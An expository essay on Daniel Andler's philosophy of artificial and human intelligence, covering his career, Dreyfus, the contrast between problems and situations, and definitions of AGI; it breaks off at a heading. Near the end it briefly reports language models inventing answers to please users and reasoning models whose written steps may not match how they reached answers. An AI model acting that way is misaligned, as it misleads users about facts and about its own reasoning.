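# Daniel Andler on artificial and human intelligence: the "double enigma"

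## From mathematical logic to the philosophy of artificial intelligence

Daniel Andler (born 1946) is a French philosopher of cognitive science, the study of how minds work, which includes psychology and neuroscience. He is professor emeritus at Sorbonne Université and a member of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques. In *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, Andler (2023) sets out to solve what he calls a double enigma. He uses "enigma" for something that baffles us but that we have some hope of solving, unlike a mystery, which is beyond our understanding, or a problem, which is a task within reach. One enigma is artificial intelligence (AI), which keeps progressing without seeming to get any closer to human intelligence. The other is human intelligence itself, which people recognise easily but cannot define clearly. His answer is that human intelligence consists in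 dealing with situations, while an AI system only solves problems that people have already formulated. He therefore considers an AI with human intelligence a goal without an object.

Andler trained in mathematics and philosophy and began his career as a mathematician, taking a junior teaching post at Orsay, near Paris, at 21. He specialised in model theory, the branch of logic that studies which mathematical structures make a given set of formal sentences true. He went on a fellowship to Berkeley, then the world's leading centre for model theory, and earned a doctorate there in 1973. He went on teaching mathematics in France until 1989. Andler's *Academic CV* (2025) then lists chairs of philosophy at Lille (1989), Nanterre (1993) and Paris-Sorbonne (1999). A seminar on AI had started his move to philosophy while he was at Berkeley.

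### Dreyfus's seminar

The first AI programme was familiar to a logician. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, including the economist Herbert Simon, saw that a computer can manipulate any kind of symbol, not only numbers. In their approach, called symbolic AI, symbols stood for things a person can consciously think about, and programs derived new sentence-like expressions from old ones by explicit rules, much as a logician derives a theorem. These programs worked in "micro-worlds", simplified models of some domain, but nobody managed to extend them to the real world. Engineers then tried to extract from human experts the rules they followed.

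Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher recently appointed at Berkeley, thought the whole programme mistaken. He drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, which he had discovered during a year at the École normale supérieure in Paris. Andler joined his seminar in 1970 and heard John Searle, John Haugeland and Charles Taylor speak there. In a January 2024 interview with Florian Forestier for the *Revue politique et parlementaire*, Andler said he learned there that showing a machine cannot think is much harder than he had imagined, and that common-sense intuitions do not settle the matter. Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do*, published in 1972, grew out of the seminar. Andler co-translated it into French in 1984 and wrote a preface.

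Dreyfus's argument starts from ordinary skill. Someone who drives through a town or keeps up a conversation relies on much that nobody taught them as a rule, such as that people step aside for a pram or that a pause can be an answer. A programmer could try to write all this down, but Dreyfus (2007) argued in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that the deep difficulty is knowing which facts are relevant in the situation at hand, not storing them. A rule for picking out the relevant facts will apply in some circumstances and not in others, so the program needs another rule for deciding when to use it, and so on without end. People seem to avoid this regress without a final rule, because they are already involved in what they are doing, and some things around them matter to them while others do not.

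Philosophers call this the frame problem, at least in its broad version. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a system with no magic in it can think and act in ways that are sensitive to relevance, when relevance depends on context. Dreyfus traced part of the problem to the assumption, shared by AI researchers and most cognitive scientists, that internal representations guide all intelligent behaviour. He also rejected the fallback position that common sense is a long list we simply haven't finished. Dreyfus (2012), in *Introductory essay*, disagreed with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who held that the "background" of our actions is a collection of implicit states of mind that we could always, in principle, make explicit.

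There are two claims here. The first is that nobody can write the background out as rules. The second, that the background involves no representations at all, is less secure, and even sympathetic readers have resisted it. Cappuccio and Wheeler object that such a strict ban on representations keeps Dreyfus from adequately explaining how the background works, and in particular how people can transform it. Andler can give up the second claim, because nothing in his later case against AI seems to depend on it.

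### Connectionism and the turn to cognitive science

In 1984, the year of the translation, Andler met Simon, one of the founders of the symbolic programme, and criticised the programme in front of him in a talk at a conference in Simon's honour. Soon afterwards, on a visit to the United States, Andler met the psychologist Jay McClelland, who introduced him to a rival approach.

Connectionists stopped trying to model conscious, sentence-like thought. They built networks of very simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and joined them by connections of adjustable strength. Designers show such a network many examples rather than giving it rules, and after each error an algorithm slightly alters the connections to bring the next answer closer to the right one. What the network "knows" is spread across its connections, at a level well below anything a person could report. Andler was close to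 the start of this work. In 1985 he organised a round table where Yann LeCun, then a doctoral student in the office next to his in Paris, met Geoffrey Hinton, and the two became leading figures in the technology. After a long period out of favour, the method returned with faster chips and better mathematics. It beat every competitor in an image-recognition contest in 2012 and came to dominate AI under a new name, deep learning.

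Andler's interest in the 1980s, though, was in connectionism as a theory of cognition. AI seemed to him to have stalled, and he had come to think that cognitive science was the right field in which to ask whether machines can think. He spent much of the next two decades building up cognitive science in France. In 2000 the École normale supérieure asked him to create a Department of Cognitive Studies, which he directed until 2005.

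Here he differs from Dreyfus, at least in temperament. A strict follower of Dreyfus would have little reason to found a department of cognitive science. In *Phenomenology in artificial intelligence and cognitive science*, Andler (2006) separated the two fields that Dreyfus had attacked together. He judged that AI had been transformed and had "all but surrendered" to the phenomenological critique. For cognitive science it was "far too early for anything like a verdict", since some researchers were by then working on the issues that the phenomenologists had raised, and might or might not be distorting them. The judgement on AI was reasonable in 2006, when the symbolic programme had been in retreat for years. It no longer describes the field's ambitions well, since by Andler's own more recent account language models brought back the original aim of matching or surpassing human intelligence.

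Andler took the theme of context from Dreyfus and developed it in his own work. In 2000 he contributed "Context and background. Dreyfus and cognitive science" to a volume of essays in Dreyfus's honour and published "The normativity of context". His later books depend on both normativity and context. He also took from Dreyfus the contrast between a problem and a situation. He told Forestier that he had tried to make this contrast more radical by arguing that anyone who gives an AI system the relevant features of a situation has already done the part of the work that requires intelligence. Dreyfus had mainly criticised rule-based programs. Andler applies the point to trained networks too, because he regards both as algorithms that take an input and return the solution to a problem.

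Andler also divides common sense in two, where AI researchers tend to speak of a single "common-sense problem". One part is a stock of facts that people learn from experience, mostly in early childhood. The other is the ability to approach a situation in a way that usually lets one cope with it. Andler sees no conceptual obstacle to giving a machine the facts, and language models, which absorb most of the text on the web, have already gone a long way towards this. He thinks only the ability to cope is out of AI's reach. This position is narrower than Dreyfus's and less open to refutation, since no amount of factual knowledge in a machine counts against it. But it depends entirely on showing that the ability to cope is something other than having more knowledge, better organised.

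### Critical naturalism

Andler regards *La silhouette de l'humain* (2016) as his main achievement, and the Académie elected him the year it appeared. The book runs to nearly 600 pages, and little of its argument concerns AI. Its subject is naturalism, roughly the view that human beings, including their minds, are part of nature and that scientists can study them as such. Andler treats naturalism as a way of going about inquiry, and he thinks the question philosophers usually ask about it, whether it is true, has no answer. His naturalism rests on two heuristics, or working rules. The positive one, empiricism, is "Look first!" The negative one, which he calls default monism, is "Don't take the reigning dualisms for granted!" A dualism is any division that sets one part of reality apart from the rest, such as mind from matter or the human sciences from the natural ones. What counts as looking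 and which dualisms reign both vary with the period, which is why naturalists of different centuries can seem to have little in common.

This leaves two questions that one can answer only by examining research in cognitive science, neuroscience, evolutionary psychology and anthropology. The first is whether these programmes are promising, and Andler's answer is an unambiguous yes. The second is what they show about the nature of the mind when they succeed. Here he reports a rich and many-sided picture, along with some embarrassment at how empty our earlier concept of the mind was.

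Andler's naturalism is "critical" in three senses. First, he examines the assumptions, methods and results of cognitive science, and above all its sweeping programmatic claims, because the science is young and fragile yet has an enormous influence on how people understand themselves and run their institutions. Second, he grants scientists special authority over the local questions they can investigate, but not the last word on what their findings contribute to the overall picture. Third, he therefore rejects the habit, common among radical naturalists, of debunking human self-understanding in the name of science. He argues that naturalists are committed to looking at the world without blinkers, including scientific ones.

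The research has produced patchy and often disputed results, and many explanations that pass for naturalistic are only partly so. Andler also sees a more radical limit, which concerns a central human capacity, the ability to behave appropriately in most real-life circumstances. Suppose a colleague arrives at a meeting in tears, and someone has to decide whether to carry on with the agenda, take her outside or pretend not to notice. Psychologists may explain how that person reads her face, remembers her troubles and suppresses a first impulse to speak, but they will not learn from those processes whether taking her outside was the right thing to do. Calling behaviour appropriate means judging it by a standard, and Andler holds that appropriateness is normative in a strong sense that seems to resist any naturalistic account.

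Many naturalists would dispute this. Biologists already speak of organs that work well or badly, and a heart that fails to pump is not doing what natural selection shaped hearts to do. Perhaps appropriate behaviour is a very complicated case of the same thing. Andler presumably uses the phrase "in a strong sense" to mark his disagreement. Selection might explain why people in general care about distressed colleagues, but it is hard to see how it could determine what this colleague needed on this particular morning. Still, Andler concludes only that the capacity "seems to be out of reach".

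### Back to artificial intelligence

Andler returned to AI in the late 2010s, when governments had begun to notice its strategic importance. The large language models (LLMs) behind systems such as ChatGPT arrived while he was working on his book. An LLM is a deep-learning network built as a transformer, a 2017 design that relates each word in a passage to the others, including distant ones. Engineers train the network on vast quantities of text by hiding a word, or the next word, having the network predict the hidden word, and correcting the error. A second, much smaller round of training uses people's judgements of the network's answers, and improves the results more than researchers had expected.

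The new systems made him uncomfortable. He told Martina Bacaro, in *Intervista a Daniel Andler*, that he had begun to feel like a philosopher who writes about quantum physics without grasping the mathematics. He had also long thought of AI as purely reactive, but these programs generated entirely new texts. He concluded that he could not dismiss them as "the same old story". The book's argument nevertheless goes back to the limit he had reached in 2016. He extends to intelligence what he had said of appropriateness, that it is a norm we apply to behaviour rather than a process or function inside the head. If so, psychologists will not find intelligence among the mental faculties, and engineers will not reproduce it by copying those faculties one by one.

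There is a gap between the two books, however, because a limit on what scientists can explain is not necessarily a limit on what engineers can build. Andler himself gives evidence of this in the opening pages, where he recalls Giambattista Vico's principle that we understand what we make and observes that computers violate it, since their makers often have to watch a program run to find out what it does. Developers of deep-learning systems have admitted to him that they do not know why their models work. One could therefore accept everything in *La silhouette de l'humain* and still expect that somebody will one day build a machine that behaves appropriately, as judged by human beings. To rule this out, Andler needs the further claim that a machine never faces a situation at all, and the argument of the 2023 book depends mostly on that claim.

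### Public role since 2023

Translations of the book have appeared in Italian (Einaudi, 2024), Arabic (2025) and Mandarin (Taipei, 2026), and a Greek one is in preparation. Andler lists a revised and enlarged French edition in Gallimard's Folio Essais paperback series for September 2026.

Much of his other work now links research and policy. From 2019 to 2024 he directed the Académie's project on emerging technologies and "collective wisdom", with funding from the Fondation Simone et Cino Del Duca. Since October 2024 he has sat on the scientific council of the parliamentary office that advises French legislators on science and technology. Since January 2025 he has also co-chaired the ethics committee that his academy shares with the Académie des sciences.

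He also often speaks in public, on the radio stations France Culture, France Inter and RFI and at bookshops, festivals and hospital training days. In 2024 he took part in a *New York Times* debate at the VivaTech fair in Paris on whether AI will reveal the best of humanity, and in 2025 he shared a panel on AI and science with LeCun, his neighbour from the 1980s. At a Paris conference on AI companions in January 2026, he asked whether to ban them and, given the uncertainty, proposed watching them very closely.

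## Why Andler says human intelligence is not problem solving

Andler's 2023 book has ten chapters in two parts. The first five chapters cover the history of AI, from its sources in logic and cybernetics to language models. Andler begins with what he calls a "strategic retreat", in which researchers gave up, one after another, their hopes of building a machine that really thinks, equals human intelligence and can turn to any task. Boisseau (2024), in *Daniel Andler, Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, considers these chapters the most complete and illuminating history of AI in French. Andler makes his argument in the second part, where he analyses intelligence itself in chapters 6 to 8, then takes up super-intelligence and ethics in the last two.

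### The dolphin and the two enigmas

The book opens with a story that Andler asks readers to accept as true for the sake of introduction. A pregnant dolphin signalled to a young researcher studying her that the researcher was pregnant too, which the researcher did not know. We want to know both how this happened and why it seemed impossible. The first explanation is a causal chain from echolocation (the dolphin's use of echoes to perceive things) to communication between the two, with some links still missing. The second concerns our assumptions about what an animal can detect, understand and communicate. When Andler calls something an enigma, he expects both explanations, whereas a problem needs only a solution.

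Andler considers AI an enigma because researchers aim at an intelligence equal to ours and make constant progress, yet the target never seems any nearer. His solution is that the target is a chimera. Intelligence in the human sense, unlike pumping blood, is not a definite function that an engineer could give to a mechanism. It took us so long to see this because people show intelligence by using particular capacities, such as memory or calculation, and each of these seems achievable for AI. We therefore suppose that intelligence is the whole collection of capacities, and that a machine with all of them would be intelligent. But each time engineers reproduce one, they find that it did not amount to intelligence, a pattern Andler calls the "curse of AI".

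Many AI researchers see the curse as a bad habit of their critics, who insist that chess or conversation requires intelligence until a machine can do it, and then change their minds. Andler does give a reason, and it covers every task in advance, but this also means that no new achievement can count against his view. There is an enigma only for those who agree that AI has come no closer to its target. In a chapter written with Mehdi Khamassi, who works on robots and cognition, Andler describes how far professional opinion has moved, and the two compare the arrival of ChatGPT to a knockout blow against scepticism (Andler and Khamassi, 2026, *IA, quo vadis ?*).

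Human intelligence is the other enigma. Andler thinks intelligence is a norm that applies to behaviour, so he disagrees with the many psychologists who say cognitive scientists are explaining it as they have explained depth perception. He also rejects the cliché that intelligence is elusive, because people talk about it all the time and measure it with tests that have survived a great deal of criticism. He again blames the confusion on how we study the faculties. We examine them one at a time, by introspection or in the laboratory, and don't find intelligence in any of them.

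Both enigmas thus arise from the same mistake about faculties, which is the main link between them. They are also linked historically, because AI and cognitive science began as a single project.

Andler holds that intelligence does not reside in any single mental faculty or in any combination of them. One can accept the first claim and still doubt the second. A good match is a judgment on how a football team plays, not a property of any one player, yet a manager with eleven skilled players who worked well together would expect good matches. Andler himself grants that intelligence "undoubtedly results from our mental capacities". If so, an engineer may hope that a machine with the same capacities, properly coordinated, would also be judged intelligent. Only the difference between situations and problems could rule this out.

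### From problems to situations

At the World Policy Conference, Andler (2023) traced the view that intelligence is problem solving to the founders of AI. They wanted to build a machine that would think as humans do and to automate the solution of as many kinds of problem as possible. They treated these as one goal because they believed that thinking is nothing but the ability to solve problems. Andler has questioned this belief since at least 1987, when he published an essay asking in its title whether "problem" was a universal key. Boisseau recalls his term for the habit of treating all intelligent action as problem solving, "panproblemism".

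In chapter 6, Andler nevertheless provisionally grants that human intelligence is problem solving and asks what AI would still lack. Ait Kaikai (2025), in *Andler, Daniel (2023), Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, discusses the five candidates he considers: consciousness, meaning, common sense, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and emotion. He arrives at the view that human intelligence has two compartments, one for problems in the strict sense and one for other tasks, which may have nothing in common except that they are not problems. Ait Kaikai rightly finds this inconclusive, since a compartment defined only by what it excludes explains very little, but Andler later replaces this view. She also presents as Andler's own a definition he takes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which lists reasoning, planning, problem solving and several other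 abilities. It can hardly be his final view, because he thinks we mistake such lists of abilities for intelligence.

His mature argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is a norm for how an individual deals with their world, not a function that someone could install in a machine.
2. People show it in situations, whose context they have to organise for themselves.
3. An AI system meets no situations and only solves the problems that people put to it.
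4. So intelligence in the human sense can belong only to a human being.

A norm here is a standard for judging how apt behaviour is. Andler contrasts such judgements with measuring a piece of string in inches or a cyclist's power in kilowatts. No instrument can measure how well someone's conduct fits their world. The judgements aren't a matter of taste either, since people give reasons for them and often end up agreeing, as they do about works of art or questions of right and wrong. In Renaissance Numérique's *Artificial intelligence and human intelligence, with Daniel Andler* (2024), he calls this a strong form of normativity. He says AI systems are subject only to an objective form, in which there is nothing left to discuss once we have checked whether the answer to a problem is correct.

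A situation faces someone here and now and calls for them to act, even if only by thinking. It is singular, and the person is living through it. A problem, in Boisseau's summary of the contrast, is unambiguous and goes away once somebody answers it satisfactorily. Andler's examples of situations include deciding whether to invite an elderly aunt to a family party, speaking at a banquet and punishing a child. He also counts world poverty as a situation, since nobody imagines that it has a clear-cut solution.

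In an example that is not Andler's, a father notices that his fifteen-year-old daughter has stopped bringing friends home. Nobody has asked him a question. It may mean nothing, since teenagers go out more as they get older. She may have quarrelled with her friends, or he may have embarrassed her the last time they came. What he suspects affects what he remembers, such as her phone being silent all weekend if he suspects a quarrel, or her face at dinner if he suspects himself. This is roughly what Andler means by organising a context. The father may conclude that there is no problem and leave her alone, which could well be intelligent. Or he may settle on a question, such as how to find out whether she is unhappy without seeming to spy on her. He then has a problem for the first time, and according to Andler, an AI system can help him only from this point.

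Whatever the father does will also change the situation he is dealing with. Questioning his daughter, for example, changes her mood. Huang (2026), in *AI and Human Intelligence*, connects this part of Andler's argument to ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make sense of their everyday dealings with each other. Its founder, Harold Garfinkel, was known for experiments that upset ordinary expectations. In the one Huang describes, a teacher keeps handing back students' work and asking for improvements. At first the students assume they have done too little and revise it. Eventually they decide the teacher is being difficult, which changes the situation even though the request is the same. People respond to a situation and partly create it by acting. Huang thinks AI lacks the "accounts", or ways of making sense, that connect situations and actions.

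This adds to Andler's case because it suggests that a situation is not a fixed body of data to be handed over for analysis. It may also narrow the difference between human intelligence and AI. If what matters is revising one's interpretation during an exchange, a chatbot does something at least similar when a user's third message leads it to correct its misunderstanding of the first.

### Does the norm exclude animals and machines?

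Norms need not apply only to human beings. A shepherd can judge that a dog has worked the flock well, and a chess player can admire a move without knowing who or what made it. A machine might even satisfy a norm for behaviour more easily than a requirement about inner processes, because it would only have to behave aptly.

Andler wants to include animals. He told Forestier that all biological beings are familiar with situations, and chapter 7 is titled "Intelligence and animality". Boisseau reports that in this chapter he defines intelligence as a biological capacity of an individual to adapt to new situations and take charge of them within its *Umwelt*, the environment as that creature experiences it. By this definition the dolphin is certainly intelligent. In the Renaissance Numérique interview he describes a situation more narrowly, as what happens to "a conscious human being at a given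 moment", which would exclude the dolphin. The wider definition fits the book better, and it would be odd to open with the dolphin and then deny that she had faced a situation.

But if the dolphin qualifies, the conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds. She lacks intelligence "in the human sense" because that norm concerns how someone copes with a human world, and she lives in another one. A machine might lack it for a similar reason and still have an intelligence of its own. Huang asks whether AI could be a different kind of intelligence, superior to ours in some respects. Andler partly agrees. He and Khamassi imagine a "strange" intelligence that would develop without passing through a human stage, and whose results would astonish us as the abilities of octopuses and migratory birds do. But he denies that it would be the same thing as ours.

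### Could a situation be a very large problem?

An engineer might propose treating everything the father perceives and remembers as input and everything he could do as a possible output, then searching for the best one. That would turn his situation into a problem, though an enormous one. Andler told Forestier that it is a category mistake to think of giving an AI system a sense of the situation, because whoever picks out the relevant features has already done the intelligent part. This argument works well against older programs, whose designers had to list the features, but nobody lists them for a language model. The father can type in a rambling message, and which parts of it affect the reply depends on what the network learned in training.

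Andler has a better answer in his account of norms. To search for the best action one needs a criterion for "best", and in the father's case there are only reasons for and against. Anyone who writes down a criterion has replaced the father's situation with a problem that resembles it. Engineers, however, can train a model without writing one down. When people rate a language model's answers in the last stage of training, they can prefer a tactful reply to a clumsy one without being able to define tact. The model then learns from strongly normative judgements, even though they are disputed, without anyone having to turn them into a formula. Andler could object that judgements about old cases don't settle a new one, and he insists that we can take the measure of a situation only in singular cases. But people also rely on old cases when they meet a new one, and he would need to show what else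 they bring to it.

Andler's definition of a problem raises a related difficulty. If a problem has to be unambiguous, much of what people type into a chatbot does not qualify. Suppose someone asks what to say at a sister's wedding, given that the parents are no longer speaking. Their situation is very like the banquet speech on Andler's own list, and they have done little to turn it into a problem before asking. Either AI systems deal with more than problems, or Andler must count almost any request as a problem, in which case the person sometimes contributes only a sentence to formulating it.

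### Agents in open settings

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Andler and Khamassi describe "agentic AI" as a new field whose researchers surround language models with modules for perceiving, acting and learning. Agents now work for hours on loosely worded requests. An agent asked to change a program so that it passes a test might examine the code and report that the program is correct and the test is wrong. It would have replaced the question it was given with a better one, which is similar to what the father did when he decided that nothing needed solving. The behaviour of agents no longer fits what Andler told Renaissance Numérique in 2024, that AI is "unable to initiate a problematization process", meaning that it cannot turn a situation into a problem.

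His chapter with Khamassi is more accommodating. They distinguish solving problems from facing new situations and from identifying new problems, which they think discussions of intelligence neglect. But they also gloss new situations as "new problems", though Andler resists equating the two everywhere else. They imagine a benchmark on which AI systems would compete at asking new and relevant questions, but admit that it is far from obvious how to design one. Such a test makes sense only if some systems could do well on it. The passage may owe more to Khamassi than to Andler, since a note in the same chapter records Andler's belief that the two intelligences are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

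Andler could still reply that an agent never meets a situation, because nothing is at stake for it. His interviews support this reply, although he does not apply it in either one to agents that work for hours. He told Renaissance Numérique that a situation is centred on a particular person, with their subjectivity and personal stakes. That person copes with it with their whole body, which has a history, and develops the intelligence to preserve that body partly out of fear of losing it. He told Forestier that putting AI in a robot would not be enough, because it would lack the emotional and vital bond that a person has with their body. The agent that found the faulty test had nothing to lose if it was mistaken, and somebody else had set its goal.

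This is the most defensible version of the third premise, and it is plausible for present systems. Competent work doesn't refute it, however long the work goes on. But the premise is now a claim about life and feeling, and Andler needs it to hold for every possible machine. He offers little support for that. When Forestier asked about a silicon robot that would develop as an organism does, Andler answered that some results seem to show that silicon life is impossible, and added that he had not kept up with research on artificial life.

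### A limit on AI, or on what we call it

Machines that lack only a stake in what happens would not necessarily do anything worse than we do. An adviser with nothing at stake might give the father better advice than his friends would. Andler partly accepts this. He described to Forestier a system that works out a complete policy on a very complex social question, such as the supply of drinking water in an African country, and people judge the policy, rightly or wrongly, to be excellent. This question looks much more like world poverty than like a problem in his strict sense. His concern in this case is that people would come to trust such systems blindly and stop debating policy.

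To set a limit on performance, Andler uses a separate argument about substitutes. He and Khamassi distinguish a synthetic version of something, which is identical to the original apart from how it was made, from an *Ersatz*, which only does the same job in practice. Andler told Renaissance Numérique that no ersatz is perfect. He said that planes can land automatically but we will not replace the captain, because designers cannot foresee every contingency and the substitute will fail in some case. He presents this as a lesson of experience and doubts that anyone can find a counterexample. Even if he is right that no ersatz is perfect, that does not rule out replacing the captain, because captains also fail, and a substitute that fails in different cases, or in fewer, may still be the better choice.

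The conclusion therefore limits what we should call AI systems more clearly than it limits what they can do. The name still matters in practice, because people who believe that a system has human intelligence may let it decide what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Tremblay (2023), in *Andler, D. (2023). Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, understands Andler to mean that it would be better to drop the term "artificial intelligence" if it weren't so well established, because a machine's cognition serves a different function from ours. The reviewer for *Futuribles* explains that Andler can still keep the term because we can use it as we use "crowbar", without wondering what the crow has to do with the bar.

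The same reviewer leaves readers to judge whether Andler has proved his thesis, and values the book most for clarifying what the debate is about. Boisseau is warmer, finding the book stimulating throughout, and reports without objection his claim that it is conceptually impossible for a machine to face a situation. Tremblay, who writes for specialists in education, warns them that the book is dense but thinks it could change their idea of what education is. Ait Kaikai praises its rigour but regrets that Andler says nothing about inclusion, or about the gap between countries that can afford to invest heavily in AI and those that cannot. Drawing on Andler's book and others on AI, Huang warns us not to imagine AI as a kind of person or let enthusiasm for it mislead us about what human thinking is. Otherwise, Huang argues, we may too easily come to believe that machines can replace us and make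 many of our decisions.

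## Language models and the goal of artificial general intelligence

No achievement of a particular AI system could refute Andler's argument about situations, but later systems can disprove his claims about the systems of his day. Most of these claims are in "IA, quo vadis ?" ("AI, where are you going?"), the chapter that Andler and Khamassi drafted in October 2025 for a volume announced for autumn 2026. Much of the chapter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task rather than only one kind.

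### Three retreats

Andler and Khamassi think one can follow today's debates about AGI only by knowing what AI researchers gave up early on. The researchers first set aside inner life, meaning whatever seems to need someone who lives through it, such as consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's actions. Human thought is very hard to conceive of without these things, so the researchers also gave up on building a true copy of human intelligence and had to settle for an *Ersatz*, or substitute.

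The third retreat, from generality, mattered most in practice. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had proposed a "General Problem Solver", a program that would handle a wide variety of problems as a person does. Most researchers instead divided human activity into separate tasks and wrote one program for each. This worked because many of the tasks turned out to be manageable. Andler and Khamassi list many results in science alone, from predicting how proteins fold to sharpening the image of a black hole. For decades, few people in the field saw any need to compare their programs with human intelligence.

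A small group revived the goal of general intelligence around the turn of the century. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology and security, and Ben Goertzel published what was probably the first AGI manifesto in 2007. Supporters wanted a system that could take on any task a human can do and switch smoothly between tasks, as a driver does when multiplying two numbers for a passenger while looking for a parking space. Most of their colleagues saw this as a utopia or a marketing exercise. Deep learning made the goal more respectable in the 2010s. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could both write a poem about spring in the style of Dante and plan a first-year course on quantum mechanics, and AI companies took up the goal again.

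Language models reversed only the third retreat. Andler and Khamassi point out that this revives a question that had been dormant for decades about which other properties of human intelligence a system would need to be general at all. They mention autonomy, consciousness and morality. A developer who only wants the work done may well answer that a general system needs none of them.

### Andler on ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025

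In June 2023 Andler published an article on ChatGPT in the magazine *AOC*. Its title plays on the French title of *Much Ado About Nothing* and means roughly "much ado about a great deal". A week earlier another magazine had published a piece by him under a headline saying that AI would never reproduce human intelligence. Together, the two titles fairly summarize his first response.

Andler gave his reasons that November at the World Policy Conference. He granted that language models had transformed the practical uses of AI and had made AGI seem more plausible (Andler, 2023). But he thought that anyone who expected AGI within a few years was making two assumptions. The first was that AI would keep succeeding until it had mastered every type of problem the human mind can solve. He considered this unlikely, because the systems were imperfect and poorly understood, and success with some types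 of problem did not guarantee success with the rest. The second was that mastering every type of problem would amount to human-level intelligence. He argued against the promise of human-level AI on the grounds that the leading scientists in the field agreed AI would stagnate without new ideas, and that human intelligence does more than solve problems. Only the argument about human intelligence addresses the second assumption, because a shortage of ideas might slow AI down but would not affect whether mastering every type of problem is enough.

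In his interview with Bacaro, Andler guessed that a third era of AI was beginning, in which researchers would combine the symbolic and connectionist approaches. However, he mostly expected consolidation. He thought that in five or ten years people would have better systems and more practical sense in using them, much as drivers learned to adjust to wet or icy roads, but would not think about AI in a fundamentally different way.

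By October 2025 Andler seemed more impressed by language models, though some of the change may come from his co-author, Khamassi. Andler and Khamassi write that what these models can do suggests the beginnings of real intelligence. They call the progress indisputable but decline to predict whether it will last, and they think AI far more powerful than today's could arrive within years or decades. Andler still held that none of this leads to human intelligence.

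### Three definitions of AGI

People who disagree about whether AGI is near often mean different things by it. Andler and Khamassi separate three definitions:

- **D1:** AI that can do any task that deals in information, is within human reach, can be set and completed in ordinary language, and has a result whose quality one can quantify.
- **D2:** AI that can do everything human intelligence can do.
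- **D3:** AI that is like human intelligence, in other words a true copy of it.

D1 is the weakest and D3 the strongest. Andler and Khamassi admit that none of them is entirely clear, because all three refer to human abilities and there is no agreed account of human intelligence.

D1 comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that AGI "is already here" but also predicted that it would certainly be achieved. They reconciled these seemingly contradictory claims by saying that generality comes in degrees, so language models were already somewhat general and would become more so without any sudden breakthrough. Andler and Khamassi respect the article but call it a plea on its authors' own behalf, since Agüera y Arcas was a vice-president at Google Research and Norvig had been a director of research at Google. They also doubt that models were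 close to satisfying even D1, because models could not do tasks too unlike the examples in their training data.

Andler objects mainly to D2. In a talk at the Collège de France, he took AGI to mean human-like or human-level intelligence, a system that could stand in for a person in any cognitive process. He said that people imagine AI approaching this goal "asymptotically" as it solves more problems, and that this expectation rests on an illusion. In the title of an essay announced for autumn 2026, he asks whether AGI is a "mirage" or an "illusion of continuity". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that there is such continuity. Andler could accept that AI will make continuous progress through the tasks in D1 and still deny that this brings it any closer to D2, because much of what people use their intelligence for does not meet D1's conditions. For example, a head teacher deciding whether to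 suspend a pupil can put both the question and the answer into words, but nobody can quantify how good the decision was.

Andler infers that artificial and human intelligence are incommensurable, which may be too quick. In geometry, where the term comes from, the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both, yet the diagonal is still longer than the side. Similarly, the head teacher's colleagues may agree that she handled the matter better than her predecessor would have, though none of them could measure the difference. Andler's own account of norms allows for this kind of reasoned agreement, and they could presumably also agree that a machine's recommendation was better than hers. To call D2 a mirage, Andler therefore has to show, beyond the lack of a measure, that the machine and the head teacher are not doing the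 same thing at all. For that he again relies on his claim that AI systems never face situations.

He is also sceptical about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself so fast that people can no longer follow it. He told Renaissance Numérique that super-intelligence is a belief that comes from science fiction, and that it seems plausible only because a century of stories has made it familiar. At the World Policy Conference, he described the usual fear as AI reaching human-level intelligence and then, almost immediately, superhuman intelligence. That sequence would not begin if AI is not on the way to human-level intelligence.

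But a singularity would need a system that is very good at AI research, not D2. Much of that research consists of tasks with measurable results, such as making a model answer more questions correctly with less computing power. A system could excel at these tasks and still be hopeless at deciding whether to suspend a pupil. The fact that novelists thought of the singularity first does not count against the idea either.

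### Language models as they were in 2025

Andler and Khamassi assembled their evidence against language models between the release of ChatGPT and the autumn of 2025, and it is best read as a record of that period. The models made things up. For example, ChatGPT might credit a well-known author with a plausible book they never wrote, complete with publisher, date and page count. Andler and Khamassi partly blame developers, who had built in a tendency to satisfy users, so that a model would invent an answer rather than indicate that it had none.

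The models also failed questions that a child could answer. Asked how long thirty shirts take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, ChatGPT answered thirty hours. Asked for the name of the only daughter of Laura's mother, it replied in effect that it did not know. The Laura example comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and dates from 2023, so it was already old when the chapter was drafted. Andler and Khamassi put the average error rate at around 20%, but this average is not very informative because, as they add, the rate varied enormously with the model, the subject, the task and the user's skill.

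Andler and Khamassi also argue that in 2025 a higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, did not justify the predictions about a language model that it would justify about a person. When someone passes a difficult examination, we expect them to manage similar tasks, and certainly easier ones. This expectation comes from a folk theory of intelligence based on long experience of other people. The theory does not allow for a person who regularly solves very hard mathematical problems and regularly fails very easy ones, except through stress or inattention, but language models in 2025 had this profile. Andler and Khamassi quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in April 2025 that the easier a task is to measure with benchmarks, the less likely it is to resemble the complex work that defines a profession.

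Developers had hoped to cure many of these failures with "reasoning" models. These are language models with extra training or added components that lead them to break a problem into parts, write out the steps and check the result before answering. Andler and Khamassi report three objections. The first was that the models still made mistakes in mathematics, which Johan Boye and Birger Moell had documented in February 2025. The second came from researchers who thought that the models didn't reach their answers through the reasoning they wrote out. Andler and Khamassi cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple that was still in dispute as they wrote. If these researchers were right, the old limits remained, and the written steps also misled users about how the models worked. The third objection was that a system that merely imitates the reasoning in its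 training data is no evidence that AI can discover new principles. Some critics were already talking of a plateau.

### What new results could refute

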